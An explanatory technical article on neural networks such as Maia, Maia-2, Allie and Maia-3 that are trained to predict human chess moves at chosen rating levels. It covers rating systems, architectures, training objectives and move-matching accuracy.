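# Chess Networks Trained to Imitate Human Players at Specific Skill Levels

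## Chess ratings, engines and the prediction of human moves

Chess programs have outplayed the best humans since about 2005, and most of the work on them has gone into making them stronger. A smaller group of researchers has wanted a program that plays as people do at a chosen skill level, including the mistakes common at that level. Their main tool is the human-imitation network, a neural network trained to predict the moves humans played rather than the best moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, the best known of these networks. Later ones include Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie. All of them depend on two older technologies, rating systems, which measure a player's skill as a number, and engines, which are programs that choose moves.

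### What a rating measures

A chess rating is a number for predicting results. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960, only the difference between two ratings matters. If player A has the rating $R_A$ and player B the rating $R_B$, then A's expected score in a game between them is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a 100-point advantage the power of ten is 10 to the −0.25, or about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56 = 0.64: the stronger player should take 64 points from 100 games. For a 400-point advantage the power of ten is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1 = 0.91. The official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), gives .64 and .92, because Elo's table follows a normal curve and the formula a logistic one.

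The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) derive the formula from each player's odds of beating a typical opponent. They take the odds of one player beating another to be the first player's odds divided by the second's. Logarithms turn that quotient into a difference, so a single number per player is enough. On Elo's scale, every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. Elo chose the scale so that a 200-point lead would mean an expected score of about 75% (the formula gives 76%).

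After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and expected score. FIDE sets K at 20 for most established players below 2400. Against an opponent rated 100 points higher, such a player has an expected score of 0.36, so a win adds 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points and a loss subtracts 7.2. The formula doesn't include the moves played, so two players can both be rated 1500 even if one is good at openings and poor at endgames and the other is the reverse.

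Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the Elo formula against roughly 2.1 million tournament games between players rated 2000 or more and found it largely accurate, with two distortions. White's first-move advantage is worth about 35 points, and much weaker players did slightly better against strong opponents than the formula predicts. In games between engines, which have their own rating list, Berg found that the stronger engine instead did better than predicted, so a 200-point gap does not imply quite the same result between engines as between people.

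Maia's training games come from Lichess, a free online chess platform that rates players with Glicko-2, a system related to Elo's. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, objected that Elo's method treats every rating as equally precise. Glicko-2 stores a measure of uncertainty with each rating, and inconsistent results raise the uncertainty and make the rating change by more. New Lichess players start at 1500. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report a mean rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Each player has a separate rating for each speed of game, from bullet (one minute per player for the whole game) through blitz and rapid to classical.

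A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. As Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains, ratings from different sites and federations are not directly comparable, and Lichess ratings are often higher than those of FIDE or Chess.com. Engine ratings are even less comparable to human ratings, since engines earn them by playing one another. Maia's rating bands, each 100 points wide, use Lichess ratings, so a player in the 1500 to 1599 band might have quite a different rating at a local club.

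### How an engine chooses a move

Older chess engines, such as the free program Stockfish in its original form, score positions with rules that experts wrote and tuned by hand, and search an enormous tree of possible continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which replaced the handwritten rules with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and a value, which estimates the game's outcome on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a volunteer project's open-source version of the same design. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, Leela gives the value as a win, draw and loss score instead of a single number.

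The policy alone rates moves without exploring what might follow. To improve on it, AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations guided by a policy and a value. Each pass down the tree of continuations, called a playout, starts at the current position and follows one move after another. At each step the search favours moves with a high policy probability, moves that led to good values in earlier playouts, and moves that earlier playouts have seldom visited. When the playout reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates the position and the search adds it. The new value then counts towards the average of every move along the path. After the last playout, the engine either plays the most visited move from the current position or draws one at random in proportion to the visits.

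Search can come to favour a move with a low policy probability. Suppose a queen sacrifice starts with a probability of 2%. If the first few playouts that try it return high values, the search sends more playouts to it, until it has more visits than the natural recapture. Chess players would call this calculation, because the merit of the sacrifice appears only in positions several moves later, which the search has visited. The network makes the search selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and won 28 games and lost none in a 100-game match.

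AlphaZero learned from games against itself, with no human games at all. Training adjusted the network's parameters, written θ, to reduce this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the network's predicted value, so the first term shrinks as the prediction becomes more accurate. The second term is smallest when the policy $\mathbf{p}$ matches $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the move probabilities produced by the search. The last term keeps the parameters small. The second term matters most for what follows, because it trains AlphaZero's policy to predict the outcome of AlphaZero's own search. A single evaluation of the network then captures part of what the search needed many evaluations to find. Replacing $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ with a human player's move gives, roughly, the policy target of a human-imitation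 network.

A network can also play without search. In greedy play, it always chooses the policy's most probable move. Lc0 has a mode for this, which its developers recommend for Maia. In sampled play, the network draws a move at random according to the policy's probabilities. The two methods can differ considerably in strength. For example, if a policy gives 50% to a sound knight move, 30% to a harmless pawn push and 20% to a capture that loses the queen, sampled play loses the queen in that position one time in five, while greedy play never does.

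### Measuring a mistake

To say how bad a move was, researchers need a judge stronger than the player, and they generally use Stockfish. Its evaluations come in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Centipawns suit programs better than people, because the same loss can decide one game and make no difference in another. Lichess therefore converts them into a chance of winning:

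$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208 \times \text{centipawns}}} - 1\right)$$

Giving away 300 centipawns lowers a player's winning chances from 50% to about 25% in a level position, but only from about 97.5% to 93% when the player is already 1,000 centipawns ahead.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the same idea to define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Only the first of the two moves above is a blunder by this definition. In a level position, the threshold is a loss of about 110 centipawns by the Lichess formula, but the exact figure depends on which games are used to estimate winning chances. Lichess fitted its curve to games among players rated about 2300, while McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted how often players in their own collection of Lichess games went on to win from each evaluation.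 A borderline move can therefore be a blunder under one conversion but not the other.

### From the best move to the human move

Imitation learning trains a system on recorded human actions so that it does what a person would do in the same situation. It is usually used to bring machines up to human level at tasks people do better. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that chess is the reverse case, because the people in their data play far worse than existing programs. They wanted the network to play at the human level, including the errors, so instead of asking what move should be played, as engine builders do, they asked, "What move will a human at this skill level play?"

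The best move in a position can differ from the move a human is most likely to play. For example, a bishop sacrifice might win by force, but only if five accurate moves follow, while a plain recapture keeps the game level. A strong engine would sacrifice the bishop. A network imitating players rated 1500 should give most of its probability to the recapture, because most of those players would recapture. If it put 90% on the sacrifice, it would play better chess but predict those players' moves less accurately.

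Matching people's results is much easier than matching their moves. An engine may score as well as a person against the same opponents and still choose different moves in most positions. A table of past games is not enough to predict moves, because nearly all positions in real games arise only once. No predictor can be right every time. *Introducing Maia* (2020) points out that players with the same rating have different styles, and that even a single player might choose a different move on seeing a position twice.

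They also seriously considered the possibility that weaker players might choose the same good moves as stronger ones but make random blunders more often. If so, 1100-rated players would differ from stronger players only in how often they blundered, and a network could learn their good moves but nothing about their errors. The project would then have failed. Data are needed to determine whether human mistakes have a pattern.

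The most obvious use for a network that captured such a pattern was as a practice partner. Losing every game to a superhuman engine is neither fun nor instructive. The common remedy is to limit how many moves ahead the engine searches, which makes it beatable, but its moves match human choices poorly. Another use was teaching. An engine recommends the move it would play itself, which may be sound only for a player who can handle what comes next. Maia Chess suggested that a network could go through a player's games and separate the predictable mistakes from the random ones, since the predictable ones are the ones worth practising against. A model of human error could also warn players, before they move, that many people go wrong in that position.

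McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also had a purpose beyond chess. They expected people and machines to work together in fields such as medicine and law, where a system that models individual human decisions could assist or teach better than one that only outperforms people. Chess was a convenient place to test this because programs are strong enough to cover the very wide range of human skill, and online games record each position and the time taken for each move. People played more than a billion such games in 2019 alone.

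### Moves that come from calculation

People choose chess moves by calculation as well as recognition. A player might consider a capture, picture the recapture, notice a fork at the end of the line and look for a safer move. The game record keeps only the move played, so a human-imitation network learns from many moves without ever receiving the reasoning that led to them. Maia also predicts without search, passing the position through the network once to produce a policy.

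To predict a move that a player found by calculation, a network might rely on patterns in the present position that tend to go with certain moves, such as an exposed king and a queen nearby. Training might instead produce learned look-ahead, a computation inside the network that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. This would take place in the network's layers during a single evaluation, without anyone having designed it. In Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, programmers write the search, and it calls the network again for each new position.

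There are reasons both to expect and to doubt that a network trained to predict human moves will learn to look ahead. When a player rated 1900 finds a three-move combination, a network that can work it out has a good chance of predicting the first move. When a player rated 1100 overlooks the same combination, working it out leads to a wrong prediction, unless the network can also tell that this player will miss it. By this argument, look-ahead should help less in predicting weak players' moves than strong players' moves, though even weak players anticipate some moves.

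It is just as hard to determine by argument how strong such a network will be. Suppose 60% of the players in a rating band find the best move in a position and the other 40% are spread over several bad ones. A network that has learned these proportions and always plays the most probable move (greedy play) will choose the best move every time, while a player from the band errs 40% of the time. If 60% of the players instead choose the same bad move, the network will always choose it too. The network should also do worse than the players in positions where they found their moves by calculating further than it can reproduce in a single pass. These cases raise the questions of whether learning to predict human moves teaches a network to calculate and whether it can become stronger than the players it copies.

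## How the networks are built, trained and told a player's rating

Maia, Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 all learn from examples that consist of a position from a human game, the level of the players, and the move played next. Training adjusts each network to give that move a higher probability. The designs differ a good deal in how they represent the board, how much of the earlier game they use, and where the rating enters the calculation.

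### What the training objective rewards

Write $s$ for the position, $r$ for the rating and $m$ for the move the human played. A network with parameters $\theta$ gives that move the probability $p_\theta(m \mid s, r)$. The cross-entropy loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average over $N$ examples of the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(m_i \mid s_i, r_i)$$

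The training loss for an example is 0 if the network gave the human's move a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The loss doesn't depend on how good the move was, so a move that loses the queen is the correct answer if the player made it.

To see what an ideal network would do, suppose that a very large number of players with the rating $r$ reached the same position, and that a fraction $q(m)$ of them chose each move $m$. The average loss in that position splits into two parts:

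$$-\sum_m q(m)\log p(m) \;=\; -\sum_m q(m)\log q(m) \;+\; \sum_m q(m)\log\frac{q(m)}{p(m)}$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of $q$, depends only on the players, so no network can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The loss is therefore smallest when the policy matches the players' own distribution of moves, including how often they make each error.

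Suppose that 60% of players recapture a piece, 30% retreat and 10% leave a rook hanging. A policy that gives the moves these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.90. A policy that gives 90% to the recapture and 5% to each of the other moves has a loss of 1.26, although it would hang the rook half as often if its moves were sampled. Both policies have the same most probable move, so they have the same move-matching accuracy despite their different losses.

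Real networks fall short of this ideal. Because positions rarely recur, the training set usually holds a single move for each, and the network has to estimate the distribution from similar positions. The inputs also determine whose distribution the network estimates. Without the clock as an input, $q$ mixes players with four minutes left and players with forty seconds left. Adding an input $h$, such as the clock or the earlier moves, replaces $q(m \mid s, r)$ with $q(m \mid s, r, h)$. This can't raise the lowest possible loss, and it lowers it if $h$ carries information about the move that the other inputs lack.

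All four projects also train their networks to predict the result of the game, a prediction called the value. Maia, Maia-2 and Allie use squared error as the loss for this, so the ideal prediction is the average result among the people who reached such positions. The value might favour White in a position that an engine rates as equal, because few players at that skill level find Black's only good defence.

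### Maia: nine networks

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg adapted Leela's network design and trained nine copies, called Maia, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each is a convolutional network that receives the position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, such as one marking the white knights and another marking the black pawns. Each convolutional layer recalculates the numbers on every square from those on the square and its neighbours, so information spreads across the board from layer to layer. Maia has six blocks of two layers, and each layer produces 64 grids of intermediate numbers. The policy output has 73 numbers for each of the 64 squares, one for every way a piece might leave that square, and the software ignores the illegal moves. A second output estimates the chance that the player to move will win. Training gives equal weight to the losses for the two outputs.

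A player's rating determines which games a network learns from but is not part of its input. The 1500 network, for example, learned from games in which both players were rated 1500 to 1599. For each band, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drew 12 million games, in 20 sets of 200,000 from each of the years 2017, 2018 and 2019. They left out bullet games and dropped every move made after either player had fallen below 30 seconds. They then sampled about one move in 32, presumably to avoid filling the training batches with near-identical consecutive positions. Each network trained for 400,000 steps of 1,024 positions, or about 410 million examples counting repeats. A much larger version, with 24 blocks and 320 grids per layer, predicted moves only slightly better and required far more computation.

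A user who wants a 1500-rated opponent loads the 1500 network. No network is available between 1500 and 1600, and the user can't enter the rating of the player the network will face. Both players in every training game came from the same rating band, so the networks had no examples of how a 1200-rated player plays against someone rated 1900.

### Maia-2: ratings that redirect attention

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Its first part, which resembles Maia, uses twelve convolutional blocks to turn 18 grids into eight grids of learned features. Twelve of the input grids mark the pieces, and the others record the side to move, castling rights and any pawn that can be captured en passant. This part does not use the ratings, so a given position produces the same features for a beginner and a master.

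The ratings enter the network next as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a category and are learned along with the rest of the network. Maia-2 has an embedding of 128 numbers for each of 11 categories: below 1100, nine bands from 1100 to 1999, and 2000 or more. (A formula in the paper implies twelve categories, but its counts of training games list eleven.) Tang and colleagues chose categories over a single number because playing style does not change in proportion to rating, and because players within a band tend to make similar mistakes.

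The embeddings act on a mechanism called attention, which combines pieces of information in proportions that depend on the input. Each of the eight feature grids becomes a token, a list of numbers that later layers handle as a unit. From every token the network calculates a query, a key and a vector of content. It compares a token's query with all the keys, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding content it mixes in. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

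$$Q^* = Q + (\mathbf{e}_a \oplus \mathbf{e}_o)\,W^*, \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^*K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_a$ is the embedding for the player to move and $\mathbf{e}_o$ is the embedding for the opponent. The symbol $\oplus$ joins them end to end, and the learned matrix $W^*$ converts the result to the length of a query. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and contents, $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. In the first of two attention blocks, changing the rating from 1100 to 1900 therefore changes the weight each feature gets but not the keys or contents. For example, a feature that registers a distant threat to the king could get little weight at 1100 and a lot at 1900.

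Tang and colleagues compared this design with a simpler one that attached the embeddings directly to the board features, without attention. The simpler design was about one percentage point less accurate. They also varied the two ratings separately on a fixed set of positions. Changing the player's own rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%. Maia-2 therefore uses the opponent's rating, which Maia could not do, but the effect is small.

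Besides the policy and the value, Maia-2 has auxiliary outputs that predict which moves are legal, which piece the human moved, where it came from and went to, what it captured, and whether it gave check. These predictions aren't needed for play, but learning them improves the features the policy relies on. Leaving them out lowered move-prediction accuracy by a little over half a percentage point.

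### Allie: a game as a sequence of moves

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network trained to predict the next move of a game as a language model predicts the next word of a text. Allie receives the sequence of moves played so far, not a picture of the board. Each of the 1,968 possible moves is a token written as a starting and an ending square, so g1f3 moves the knight from g1 to f3. The two players' ratings and the time control come before the first move in the sequence. Allie is a decoder-only transformer, a stack of attention layers in which each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it.

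To predict the next move, the network has to infer where the pieces stand from the moves so far. It does this quite reliably, as its most probable move was legal in effectively every position from human games and, in randomly played games, in 96.6% of positions where the king was in check. Zhang and colleagues started training from the parameters of GPT-2 medium, an English language model, with new embeddings for the moves.

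Allie produces three outputs at each point in the game: a policy, the number of seconds a human would think, and a value. Its loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{\text{games}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(-\log p_\theta(m_i \mid \mathbf{m}_{<i}) + \big(t_\theta(\mathbf{m}_{<i}) - t_i\big)^2 + \big(v_\theta(\mathbf{m}_{<i}) - v\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_{<i}$ is everything in the sequence before move $i$, including the ratings; $t_i$ is the time the player took; and $v$ is the result (1 if White won, 0 for a draw, −1 if Black won). The first term is the cross-entropy loss from before. The policy also covers resigning, which counts as one more possible move. Zhang and colleagues later used the predicted thinking time to decide how much search to run on each move.

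Because Allie is trained on squared error for thinking time, its estimates are too short for the moves on which people thought longest. Most blitz moves take under five seconds and a few take very long, and a network trained this way predicts something near the average. A later network, in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), instead predicts a probability for each of 121 one-second intervals, separately for every legal move. In the same position, it can predict a short time for a forced recapture and a long one for a risky sacrifice.

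Allie, with 355 million parameters, is by far the largest of these networks, but size seems to add little accuracy beyond a certain point. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the network's size raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, while halving the training data lowered it by one percentage point. They concluded that the supply of human games limited accuracy more than the network's size did, even though they had started from every blitz game played on Lichess in 2022.

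### Maia-3: squares as tokens

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which again takes board positions as input. Maia-3 is a transformer with 64 tokens, one for each square, and each token can use information from all the others. A token starts with 12 numbers that show which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, is on the square. Another 12 numbers do the same for each of the seven previous positions, followed by two rating embeddings of 128 numbers, one per player. The total is 12 × 8 + 2 × 128 = 352 numbers per square. Maia-3 therefore receives the ratings at its first layer, whereas Maia-2 receives them after its convolutional layers.

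Attention by itself takes no account of where tokens are, so the designers of a transformer have to supply positions in some way. Distance, the usual choice for text, suits chess badly. The squares a1 and h8 are as far apart as two squares can be, yet a bishop crosses between them in one move. Whether that connection matters depends on the position too, since a pawn on the diagonal blocks it. Monroe and colleagues therefore let the network calculate the relations between squares afresh for each position, with a component they call Geometric Attention Bias. The score that decides how much square $i$ draws on square $j$ becomes

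$$a_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}(s)$$

where the first term is the ordinary match between query and key, and $b_{ij}(s)$ is the bias for that pair of squares in position $s$. In the two larger versions of Maia-3, the network produces the biases in three steps. It reduces each square to 32 numbers, and it compresses the resulting 2,048 numbers into a summary of 128. From the summary it works out how to mix 128 learned templates, each of them a 64 × 64 table of relations between squares. One template might link squares a rook's move apart, another those a knight's move apart.

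Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5. The ordinary match scores pick out the important pieces, the biases pick out the squares a rook on c1 could reach, and their sum singles out the knight. In the smallest standard version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters, the biases raised accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points over simpler ways of encoding position.

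The policy is also organized by square. Each of the 64 final tokens yields two vectors, one for the square as a starting point and one for the square as a destination. A move's score is the match between the two relevant vectors, so g1f3 is scored from the starting vector of g1 and the destination vector of f3. The network scores all 4,096 pairs this way, with extra terms for the piece a pawn promotes to. A separate output gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The same architecture, trained on Leela's games against itself instead of human games, became a strong engine network.

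Monroe and colleagues argue that Allie's format wastes computation, because some evidence suggests that networks given only moves rebuild the whole board at each token. Their 5-million-parameter network is nearly as accurate as Allie, which is consistent with the argument. But the two networks learned from games played in different years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

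### A rating as a point on a line

Allie and Maia-3 turn a rating into an embedding by the same method. Giving every rating from 500 to 3000 its own embedding would leave too few games for each, and 1500 and 1505 would have no more in common than 1500 and 2500. So Zhang and colleagues trained just two embeddings, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixed them for every rating $k$ in between:

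$$\mathbf{e}_k = \gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

In Allie, a player rated 1500 has $\gamma$ = 1500/2500 = 0.6, so the player's embedding is 60% the weak embedding and 40% the strong one. For Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues set the ends at 0 and 5000, with $\gamma = (5000-k)/5000$, so the same player has $\gamma$ = 3500/5000 = 0.7. A 100-point difference in rating changes $\gamma$ by 0.04 in Allie and by 0.02 in Maia-3.

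Maia-3 does not necessarily imitate a weaker player at the same setting, because training adjusts both end points and can place them anywhere that produces accurate predictions for the ratings in between. No human on Lichess is rated 5000, so the strong embedding in Maia-3 is only an extrapolation from the players who exist.

A straight-line embedding still allows for playing style that, as Tang and colleagues argue, does not change in proportion to rating. The layers that follow are nonlinear and can turn an even step in the embedding into a sudden change of move at, say, 1700. Monroe and colleagues remark that entering the rating as a plain number would have allowed just as much, but they kept the embeddings because these could later describe individual players. The straight line also avoids the rating bands of Maia-2, which treats 1500 and 1599 as identical but 1599 and 1600 as different.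 Maia-2 also puts everyone from 2000 upwards into one category, which Tang and colleagues list among its limitations.

### How much of the game the network receives

A player can find the best move from the current position, castling rights and a few other details, and the earlier moves hardly matter. Tang and colleagues therefore gave Maia-2 only the current position. This made training more efficient and let the network handle puzzles, which have no earlier moves. They thought earlier moves had little influence on human choices, though they called the evidence for this anecdotal.

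Later measurements suggest that earlier positions help more than previously assumed. Monroe and colleagues trained the 5-million-parameter Maia-3 with zero, seven and 31 earlier positions. Seven raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, mostly at low ratings, and 31 added nothing further. They attribute the gain to information about the player that a rating doesn't contain. For example, the last few moves may show that a player rated about 1200 is attacking and neglecting his own king. Because puzzles come without earlier moves, the researchers also hid a random amount of the history in 5% of training examples. This barely reduced accuracy and kept the network usable on isolated positions.

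*Otter* (2026) describes a network that takes the last 20 moves, the rating and the clock as inputs, and reports a gain of 5.24 percentage points over a baseline given only the position. It attributes the weakness of such baselines mainly to the missing history. But the gain comes from adding all three inputs, and Monroe and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they varied only the history, so part of the gain probably comes from the rating and the clock.

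The papers contradict one another on whether the original Maia used history. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg write that they gave Maia the previous 12 ply (a ply is a move by one player), which improved accuracy by about three percentage points over a version without history. Tang and colleagues, who include all four of the 2020 paper's authors, say the earlier models took six positions. Zhang and colleagues contrast Allie with Maia, which they say relies solely on the current state of the game. Monroe and colleagues, who took their test results for Maia from Zhang and colleagues, write that Maia omits history entirely.

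The accounts by the people who trained Maia deserve more weight. The released networks also run in Leela's software, whose input format holds the current board and the seven before it, according to Monroe and colleagues, so they very probably use history. The amount of history is less clear because the reported figures differ (12 ply, six positions and eight boards), but the configuration files published with Maia's code should settle it. A network trained with history still predicts a move when the earlier boards are missing, but probably less accurately, so a test that supplies only the current position would understate Maia's accuracy.

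### Whose moves the networks learned from

All of the games come from Lichess, but the selections differ.

| Network | Training games | Speed of games | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 12 million per rating band, 2017–2019 | blitz, rapid and classical | 10.3 million in each of nine networks |
| Maia-2 | 169 million, 2013–2023 | rapid | 23.3 million |
| Allie | 91 million, 2022 | blitz | 355 million |
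| Maia-3 | sampled from January 2023 to July 2025 | blitz | 5, 23 or 79 million |

The speed of the training games affects what a rating setting means. Tang and colleagues point out that a Lichess player rated 1800 in rapid is considerably weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz, so they trained Maia-2 on rapid games alone. At a setting of 1800, Maia-2 therefore imitates weaker players than Allie or Maia-3 does. Maia's bands mix the speeds, so its 1800 network was trained on games by both kinds of player.

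Ordinary players also far outnumber beginners and masters. For Allie and Maia-3, the researchers thinned out the common ratings until each 100-point range was about equally represented. For Maia-2, they capped the number of games from each pairing of ratings, so uneven pairings, such as 1300 against 1700, made up a larger share of the training data than they do of Lichess games. Both steps change how many examples the network has for estimating the ideal policy for a given pair of ratings, but not the policy itself, because both ratings are inputs. For Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3, the researchers also dropped moves made with under 30 seconds left. This does change the ideal policy, because it removes the errors people make when rushed, so these networks imitate players who are not under severe time pressure.

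### One network per band or one for all

A separate network for each rating band can devote all its capacity to one kind of player. But each network has to learn how a knight moves and what a fork looks like from its own games, and nothing keeps its predictions consistent with those of the networks for neighbouring bands. Tang and colleagues illustrate this inconsistency with a puzzle, rated 1500, in which one move gives checkmate. The Maia network for 1100 found the mate, but the one for 1700 missed it. In Maia-2, the probability of the mating move rose steadily from 22% at a rating setting of 1100 to 45% at 1900.

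They then looked for the same pattern in a large sample of positions. The probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and about 1% for Maia. This test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, and Maia's nine separately trained networks will differ a little by chance. The gap was much narrower on a looser test, which required only that the predicted move switch once from wrong to right and stay right. Around 22% of positions passed for Maia-2 and 17% for Maia. Neither test compares the predictions with what players do. A single network shared across ratings tends to vary smoothly with the rating because most of its parameters are common to all settings, and this would be true even if real improvement were bumpier.

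Sharing one network across skill levels seems to improve accuracy only slightly. Tang and colleagues report a lead of almost two percentage points for Maia-2, but that is over Maia's 1500 network applied to players of every level. They tested three of Maia's networks on three groups of players. If each group is paired with whichever of the three predicts it best, the lead shrinks to about 0.8 points, or to 0.3 for a version of Maia-2 trained on the same data as Maia. Even that difference reflects Maia-2's larger network and auxiliary outputs as well as the sharing, though Maia-2 was also at a disadvantage because it wasn't given the game's history. The practical gains are clearer, since Maia-2 has a quarter as many parameters as Maia's networks combined, includes a setting for the opponent, and makes predictions that change gradually with the rating.

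*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) returned to separate networks, with three small transformers for each 100-point band that predict the move, the thinking time and the result. Their inputs are the position, recent moves, the player's rating and the state of the clock. Johnson says this design uses more parameters in total but makes predictions better calibrated to each level. According to the abstract, the 9-million-parameter move network, without Geometric Attention Bias, falls between the 5- and 23-million-parameter versions of Maia-3 in accuracy. Each band needs its own move network, so the shared design still uses fewer parameters overall. But one small network is enough for a player who wants an opponent at only one level, and on this evidence it is only slightly less accurate.

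A network given only a rating averages over players of quite different styles. *UniMaia* (2026) proposes steering a chess policy with language. A description could in principle specify a cautious 1500-rated player who avoids trading queens, which a rating alone cannot do.

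## How accurately they predict human moves

Researchers score a human-imitation network mainly by its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which its most probable move is the one the human played. They measure this on games the network did not train on. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built the test that later projects adapted. For each rating band from 1100 to 1900, they drew 10,000 Lichess games between players in that band. They excluded the first ten ply of each game, because players memorize many openings, and every move made with under 30 seconds left, because rushed players may move almost at random. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

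### The limit set by human disagreement

No predictor can score 100% on this test. Suppose that 40% of the players in a band choose one move in a position, 35% choose a second and 25% choose a third. A predictor has to name a single move, so the best it can do is name the first one and be right 40% of the time. If $q_i(m)$ is the share of players who would choose move $m$ in position $i$, the highest possible accuracy over $N$ positions is

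$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_m q_i(m)$$

Positions with one obvious move raise this average. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie's most probable move was correct 86.9% of the time when the human promoted a pawn, 74.3% when the human castled, and 55.7% across all moves. The value of $A_{\max}$ is unknown because most positions occur only once, so nobody can count how often players would choose each move.

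In the 40/35/25 example, two players picked at random from the band would choose the same move only 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. A network that always predicts the most popular move would match a player 40% of the time, more often than another player of the same rating would. Even a network with only 50% accuracy might well predict a player's moves better than a second human's choices would.

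Extra inputs can raise this limit and lower the best possible loss. If the 40/35/25 split came from three types of player, each with a different favourite move, a predictor given the player's type could be right nearly every time.

### Why a weakened engine does not play like a weak human

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared Maia with two kinds of weakened engine. They limited Stockfish to search depths from 1 to 15 and took eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. The table gives the rating band that each predictor matched best. The numbers after Leela are its developers' internal ratings, which are not comparable to Lichess ratings.

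| Predictor | Band it matched best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and at every depth it did better on stronger players. At depth 15, its accuracy was five percentage points higher for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100. No shallow version matched weak players best, as would be expected if limiting depth made Stockfish resemble a weak human. The strongest version available was the best Stockfish predictor of 1100-rated players' moves, even though it plays far better than they do. But greater strength did not always improve accuracy.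 Depths 11, 13 and 15 differ considerably in strength but had almost the same accuracy, and depth 1 matched more moves than depth 5.

Maia Chess describes the weakened engine's play as regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in. This may be because a depth limit removes a different skill from the one weak players lack. An engine that searches three moves ahead checks every reply within that range, so it rarely misses a simple capture, but it cannot detect anything that happens on the fourth move. An 1100-rated player may follow one line for five moves and still miss a capture on the first.

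Leela's weaker versions come from stopping its training early. They matched human moves less often than the strong versions did, and each version's accuracy hardly changed with the players' rating. Leela 2700, for example, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A partly trained Leela makes many mistakes, but it learned from games against itself, and nothing in that training makes its mistakes resemble human ones.

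Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near its training band, and less accurate for players rated further above or below it. Accuracy usually peaked one band above the training band, perhaps because stronger players are somewhat more predictable in general. The lowest accuracy within the nine bands was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. Accuracy also fell for players rated above 1900, whom none of the networks had trained on, though Maia 1900 remained five percentage points ahead of the best engines.

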